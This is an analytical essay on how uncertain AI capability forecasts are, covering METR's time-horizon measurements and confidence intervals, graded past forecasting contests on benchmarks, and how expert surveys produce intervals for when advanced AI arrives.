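An AI forecaster has to start from an estimate of what today's models can do, which can easily be off by a factor of two, whereas a hurricane forecaster knows fairly precisely where the storm is now. Many forecasts of AI capability, and several models of when advanced AI will arrive, start from METR's task time horizon. METR publishes a confidence interval with each measurement, which shows how uncertain that starting point is.

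### How METR arrives at a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between a second and about 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

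Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, a curve so shallow that the model should still succeed at one in five tasks that take humans 52 hours. METR had no tasks that long, so the data barely constrain that end of the curve. METR also can't fit a 99% time horizon without a much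 larger task suite.

A model can have a 50% success rate because it always solves some tasks and never solves others. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Extra attempts therefore add little information, and the measurement's precision depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

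METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws at random, with replacement, from about 80 families of similar tasks, so some families come up more than once and others not at all. It redraws the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, then refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The calculation treats the human times as exact and the shape of the curve as correct.

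### How the intervals grew

METR published most of the figures below when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. The 2025 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the one METR gave elsewhere (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes), probably because each run of the calculation draws tasks at random. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

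| Model | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
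| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings. At METR's January estimate of one doubling every 131 days, that is about 16 months of progress.

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough long tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its time horizon, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Some bootstrap draws include very few of the tasks it failed, and the fitted time horizon is then very long.

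In January METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks, and Opus 4.6, released the next month, was again too capable for the suite. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

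The new tasks also changed the central estimates. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The later GPT-4 version had the larger fall, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. One estimate outside its old interval isn't alarming among the seven models with published before-and-after figures, but the two suites shared most of their tasks, so the estimates should have moved less than the width of the intervals suggests. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161.

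METR updated the measurements again on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, well short of the 66-hour upper end for Opus 4.6, a much older model. If the two task suites are comparable, the true value for Opus 4.6 was probably far below 66 hours.

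### Checks on the method

METR's software had been penalising steep curves by mistake, and fixing this lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Just after the fix, in March 2026, METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data, and most of them also lowered the estimates.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | down by up to 35% |
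| Leaving out tasks that are public | little change for most; down 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 h 11 min |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | down 10–15% |
| Correcting for errors in human times | down about 30% for the leading models, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The logistic curve can give a model a shorter time horizon for better results. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and with little data on very long tasks, a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

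Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR lists the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The longest listed times are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if its time was overestimated. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

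METR concludes that reasonable changes generally leave the estimate inside the confidence interval. That is true of each change alone, but their effects add up. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise in the human times lowers the standard curve's estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of the interval, and two of the other curves give slightly less. METR warns against relying on the noise-corrected figures, but so many changes in the same direction suggest that the central estimate of 12 hours was too high, a bias that a bootstrap can't detect.

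Nguyen and Fithian checked a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method. Their time horizon estimates differ most from METR's for models from the GPT-4 era, where some fall outside METR's 95% intervals, and hardly at all for the strongest models. A forecaster who extends the trend to tasks of a month or a year has to assume, without data to check it, that the relationship has no further flat or steep stretches.

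According to *How to game the METR plot*, the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, since each extra task a new model solves moves it up the logarithmic scale. This can explain why time horizons rise by multiples, but not why they rise at a steady rate. METR's fit doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the regular timing has to come from the models.

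The doubling time also depends less on the method than the levels do. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, the pseudonymous analyst guyko81 refitted the data with several kinds of curve and got doubling times between 121 and 130 days for the 50% reading. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models on different tasks and without written reasoning, likewise found noisy levels and a trend that persisted when the analysis changed. One reason is that models attempt the same tasks. If a task's listed time is too long, it inflates many models' time horizons, and part of the error cancels out when you compare them. But a stable estimate can still be imprecise. In one check in *Think Fast*, the doubling time was 319 days, with an interval from 155 to 612.

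### Level errors and trend errors

An error in measuring today's AI capability shifts every forecast milestone by the same amount of time. If the true time horizon is half the measured one, each milestone arrives one doubling time later than forecast, whether it is a year away or ten. An error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling, so it matters more for distant milestones.

Suppose a forecaster starts from 12 hours and a doubling time of 131 days. The table shows how many months it takes to reach 167 hours (about a working month) and 12,000 hours (about six working years), and how that number changes across METR's 95% intervals for the starting level and the doubling time.

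| Assumption | Months to 167 hours | Months to 12,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 16 | 43 |
| Starting level from 66 down to 5.3 hours | 6 to 21 | 32 to 48 |
| Doubling time from 107 to 161 days | 13 to 20 | 35 to 53 |

Uncertainty about the level spans about 16 months in both columns, while uncertainty about the trend grows from 7 months to 18. Uncertainty about the trend becomes the larger of the two after about nine doublings, or a little over three years. A better task suite would therefore improve short-range forecasts most. These ranges assume a constant doubling time, so they leave out the possibility that progress speeds up or slows down.

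The two errors aren't independent either. If METR overestimates the newest models, the trend line through them is also too steep, and both errors make the forecast dates too early.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, yet it finds that correcting this moves timelines by no more than about a year. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about a year at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The tenfold figure is doubtful, because Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also allows for varying difficulty, and its curve for the strongest AI models is nearly the same as the standard one. METR's alternative curves also mostly gave longer 80% horizons, not shorter ones.

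### Benchmark tasks and real work

Critics object that performance on METR's tasks is weak evidence of how well models would do real jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between the tasks and real jobs that METR has acknowledged. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. METR also says that its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project, and that models do worse on messier tasks.

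In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam compares these figures with time horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

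Naam extrapolated those longer time horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index. METR did not measure them, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Another part may come from differences in who is timed. METR times skilled people from outside the particular field, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths reflect expert speed, adjusting for this might leave a gap of only three or four times.

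If the gap stays constant at 33 times, it is a level error of five doublings, which would delay real-world milestones by less than two years at a doubling time of 131 days. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% reading grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. A widening gap would be a trend error, which is a much bigger problem for long-range forecasts.

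OpenAI's figures suggest that how fast AI capability appears to grow depends on the success rate used to measure it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October thus did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. If success keeps falling at the October rate as tasks get longer than eight hours, that length grew more than fourfold, which would be at least as fast as METR's trend. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones, so the length of task they complete 80% of the time grows more slowly.

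The October figures also put OpenAI's 50% time horizon at roughly two to three hours, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Success varies widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and a single time horizon for "AI research" leaves out most of that variation.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Without any successes, forecasters can't estimate a starting level or a doubling time for that kind of work.

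## How have intervals for AI capability progress held up?

Since 2019, five large exercises have collected probabilistic forecasts of AI progress, and enough deadlines have passed to grade many of the forecasts. The first three exercises are now mainly of historical interest, because AI models have nearly solved the tests that surprised forecasters most. Their results still show in which direction forecasters erred and whether wider intervals would have helped.

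### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on each of four tests as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The tests were MATH, which consists of competition maths problems; MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level; a test of recognising actions in videos; and a test of classifying images altered to fool the model. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, though the prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question.

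| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The misses were partly due to Hypermind's software, which capped the standard deviation that forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the cap. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a MATH forecast using software without such a cap. The score that models reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

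The MATH outcome also depended on the timing of one result. A model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If they had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A good interval therefore had to include both almost no change and half the problems solved, although most scores in between were unlikely, and people who expect steady progress won't give such an interval.

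Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, graded the forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score fell within Hypermind's distribution, but the MMLU score was far outside it. Over the first two years, three of the six graded outcomes were above Hypermind's 90% intervals, and none were below. If the outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated group would miss at least three of six about 2% of the time. They weren't independent, so the true chance is higher.

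The MMLU miss looks like bias. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two already published methods should give about 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters had therefore put half their probability on scores below what existing methods could probably reach. Steinhardt had also registered a forecast, and the outcomes fell at its 41st percentile for MATH and its 66th for MMLU. Metaculus's crowd forecast was similar and, in Steinhardt's judgement, slightly better. Both forecasts came after the surprise of 2022, which probably taught forecasters something, and two outcomes are little evidence of calibration.

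The original Hypermind forecast for MATH in 2025 had a median of 52% and a range of about 40% to 60%. By then, models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset. Wherever it was centred, a 20-point range was far too narrow for a forecast made four years ahead, because one paper could raise the score by 43 points. Steinhardt suspected that the cap was partly responsible for the narrow range.

### The Metaculus tournament

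In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. Open Philanthropy (2023) graded Metaculus's combined forecast at each question's close and recorded the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell.

Pooled over all questions, the percentiles were compatible with perfect calibration. By category they weren't.

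| Category | Example | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Best result on a language or image test | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | Progress overestimated |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Growth overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, but compatible with no bias |

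The errors on test scores and on computing power had opposite signs, so they partly cancelled out in the pooled result. Someone who relied on that result and used these forecasts to plan for AI capabilities would have been wrong in a predictable direction.

The pooled result is not strong evidence that the intervals were the right width, either. Open Philanthropy also found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. In a calibrated set, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median should be that low. If about half of all outcomes were below the median, then more than a quarter of all outcomes were below the 10th percentile, compared with a tenth in a calibrated set. The analysis used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of percentiles and the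 ideal one. With 69 questions, that gap must reach about 16 percentage points for the test to reject calibration at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss an error of this size.

Several forecasts of computing power per dollar missed because the price of graphics chips rose sharply during the pandemic, when supply was short and cryptocurrency miners were buying heavily. Other questions had little to do with AI. For instance, the 500 fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress.

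About 70% of the Metaculus forecasts on AI questions scored better than a flat distribution over the allowed range. Their average score was 0.70 on the site's logarithmic scale, compared with 2.17 for all its numerical questions. This comparison puts the AI forecasts at a disadvantage because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the outcome, which is unusual on the site.

The scores didn't get worse at longer horizons, but the estimate is too imprecise to be reassuring. The 95% interval for the effect of horizon runs from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, as seems likely, an extra year could have worsened forecasters' scores by 0.7 points, as much as their average score.

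### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

In 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of those questions have resolved. Some participants were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and others were superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved.

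| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the figures for the three test scores are probabilities of scoring at least that high, an 80% interval would have missed the result whenever the figure was below 10%. On that assumption, the superforecasters' implied 80% intervals contained one outcome in four, and the experts' contained three in four. These are group figures, so they don't show how any one participant did.

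The superforecasters gave wider ranges than the experts, but not wide enough to make up for being centred too low. Steinhardt noted that in the forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2024, the experts had a smaller gap between the median and the 95th percentile, but their distributions looked more likely to contain the outcome because they were centred higher. The experts' median for MATH was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Part of the difference in width is due to the 100% ceiling, which leaves only 20 points above a median of 80%. Still, the comparison suggests that where people centred their forecasts mattered more than how wide they made them.

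Timing also played a part. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, two years before the forecast date. The experts may simply have heard about that result sooner.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their low AI forecasts. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as it did.

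Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and even that didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly, both of which favour simple rules. A rule of no change would have done terribly on MATH. So the result is a reason to start from the trend, but it isn't evidence that trends alone would have predicted AI scores well. (The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risks.)

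### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best evidence on interval width comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, mostly through the site's newsletter and social media. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and says most had some experience in AI. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

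Each forecast in the table below is the median of the respondents' own medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so it doesn't show how wide anyone's interval was. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, and around 130 to 150 people did so for each test.

| Test | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
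|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

In total, 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%. This is far better calibration than experiments on general-knowledge questions would suggest.

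The 81% coverage is limited evidence of good calibration. However many people answered, their forecasts were scored against only five results, which depended on the same few new models. The 81% has a standard error of about 3 points if the five tests are treated as independent, but they aren't, so the true uncertainty is larger. Well under half of respondents chose to add an interval, and those who did may have had more practice than the rest. Epoch AI doesn't report how wide the intervals were. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose to about 72% during the survey and the maximum is 100%, so an interval could cover most of the possible scores without being very wide. The same people's intervals had lower coverage on questions about public concern (73%) and company revenue (58%).

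The nearly perfect median for FrontierMath is partly luck. On 20 December, after about a third of the respondents had answered the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24%. That score already beat the earlier group's median for the end of 2025, a year ahead of time (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI's figures imply that the median was around 10% before the announcement and around 50% after it. The first was much too low and the second somewhat too high, but the pooled median of 40% was close to the result. It would have missed with a different mix of early and late answers.

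Cybench was the one large miss, partly because the starting point was wrong. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, a result Binksmith and colleagues hadn't seen when they wrote the question. If respondents had started 10 points higher and expected the same gain, their median would have been 72%, which would have halved the error. Some respondents also reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores might bring unwelcome scrutiny.

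The results contain some error. The RE-Bench figure covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, so another company's model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year, and Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, which turned an interval ending at 70% from a hit into a miss.

### Forecasts of the task time horizon in 2026

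In wave 8 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% task time horizon of any model would be by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

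The institute's summary gives no quantiles for this question, so we can't tell whether the result fell inside anyone's interval. The medians do show how fast people expected progress to be. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. In January, METR estimated a doubling every 131 days, and it says the trends for 50% and 80% time horizons are very similar. At that pace, the record would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of December. The median expert seems to have expected the older, slower trend to return.

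The question remains open until 31 December, and the final value depends on which measurements count. METR added no further models to that series over the summer and changed its tasks in November. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon is a working week. If that is its 50% time horizon, and if success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% time horizon is about 3.7 hours. If success falls more steeply, the 80% time horizon would be longer. Either way, the outcome is probably above the experts' median, but perhaps not by much.

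One published forecast of the time horizon did include quantiles. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. By early March the forecast already looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). If Cotra's distribution was symmetric on a logarithmic scale, its 80th percentile was about 38 hours. A time horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, would put today's models at the upper edge of this 60% interval. That would be unremarkable for an interval, even though the median was too low, and the change of tasks makes any closer comparison pointless.

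The panel had a similar experience with LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The median expert probably did underestimate progress, but with so few problems, a forecast of even an existing model's score needs a wide interval.

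### When the pace itself changes

All of these forecasters had to guess whether the recent pace would continue. In 2026 there was an unusually clear case in which it didn't. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, reports its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text before any further training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then dropped steeply.

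METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. That is a drop of roughly 0.2 a year, up from about 0.03. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

If someone inside OpenAI had calculated an interval for 2026 at the end of 2025, using the changes since GPT-4, the interval would have been a narrow band around 0.9, because those changes were tiny and implied little yearly variation. The actual loss would have been far outside it. The Bank of England's fan charts had the same weakness before 2008, when they were based on ten stable years. OpenAI had kept the figures private, so no outsider could have stated such an interval, and this break in trend doesn't count against any forecaster's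 calibration.

The steeper fall may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into pieces after GPT-4, and it isn't clear whether the figures are adjusted for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

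Pretraining loss is also a poor measure of what models can do. From 2023 to late 2025 it was nearly flat at OpenAI, while scores on most tests rose quickly because companies had learned to train models to reason. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have greatly underestimated progress in those years.

Other measures have sped up as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. In November, after an investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher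 Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of his range is about the bottom of METR's interval, but he gave no probability for the range, so it can't be graded as a forecast interval.

A change of this size quickly moves the outcome outside an ordinary interval. If a task time horizon has been doubling every 131 days and the pace then doubles, a one-year forecast based on the old pace will be too low by a factor of about seven.

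### Bias or width?

The 2022 tournament allows a rough split between error from central forecasts that were too low and error from intervals that were too narrow. If the forecasts were bell-shaped on some suitable scale, the superforecasters' probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% put the four outcomes 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations above their central forecasts. The average, 1.4, accounts for about nine-tenths of their squared error. Their intervals would have been wide enough if their central forecasts had been 1.4 standard deviations higher, but without that change they needed to be about 1.5 times as wide. The experts' central forecasts were too low by an average of 0.7 standard deviations, but there is no sign that their intervals were too narrow, because their errors as a whole were slightly smaller than their stated uncertainty implied.

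Width was a clearer problem on Hypermind, where a 20-point range for a score four years away would have been too narrow almost wherever it was centred. In the AI Digest survey, the ranges overall were neither much too narrow nor centred far from the results. The respondents expected fast progress and got it, so their good record doesn't show that they would have done as well in a slow year.

Forecasts of AI test scores have missed more because they were biased towards slow progress than because their intervals were too narrow. Results on different tests tend to move together, so one fast year can make even a well-calibrated forecaster look biased, and a single forecasting exercise can't distinguish bias from bad luck. But forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU in both 2022 and 2023, on the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and on the hard programming problems at the end of that year, and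 their forecasts for 2026 also look too low so far. This makes bad luck a less and less likely explanation. However, forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, so adding a fixed amount to every forecast would have made that one worse.

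## How are intervals for the arrival of advanced AI produced?

Forecasters produce intervals for the arrival of advanced AI either by asking people for their probabilities or by building a model that extends a trend until it reaches some threshold. They can't base the width of an interval on the dates of earlier arrivals, because there haven't been any. Both methods involve choices that can move the ends of the interval by years or decades, and most readers never see those choices.

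### Three answers and a curve

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the forecasts for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

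Each respondent gave only three estimates. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of advanced AI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards later dates, to each person's estimates. The average of the fitted curves gave a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

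Respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the worst fits always missed the 10% or the 90% point, which are the ends of the respondent's 80% interval. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The pooled average changed very little, however, when Adamczewski used curves that pass exactly through all three points.

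The averaged curve includes both each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people, so it is much wider than the spread of respondents' medians. The thin band around the curve in the paper's chart, labelled as a 95% confidence interval, shows only how precisely the survey measured average opinion. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean respondents' forecasts had converged.

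### How the wording moves the dates

People who gave years expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than people who gave probabilities. In the version that asked for years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for a 50% chance and 50 for a 90% chance. In the version that asked for probabilities, the median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. After the fitting and averaging, the 50% point was 17 years away in the version that asked for years and 34 in the version that asked for probabilities.

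The wording also affects how much of the interval comes from the respondents. Their median answers in years give an 80% interval from 5 to 50 years ahead. Their median answers in probabilities give a lower end of 10 years but reach only 50% at the last horizon in the question, so the upper end has to come from the fitted curve.

In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards supports asking for probabilities, but it was too small and too different from AI forecasting to settle the question.

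The gap was even larger when the researchers asked 774 people about occupations instead of tasks. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, almost 70 years later than for every task. Yet a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Before answering, this group had considered four particular occupations, including surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could also explain part of the gap.

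Adamczewski calculated when the pooled chance reaches 20% and 80%, the ends of a 60% interval, for different ways of handling the same survey.

| Question | How the curves are pooled | 20% chance by | 80% chance by | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Average | 2031 | 2110 | 79 years |
| All occupations | Average | 2051 | 2843 | 792 years |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2103 | 55 years |

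The interval in the bottom row is the narrowest, although it pools two groups whose central dates are about 70 years apart. The median depends on the middle respondent and not on how far away the others are, so the interval leaves out most of the disagreement. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it's an improvement, and recommends showing the disagreement separately. For automation by 2048, the middle half of experts gave chances from 1% to 60%.

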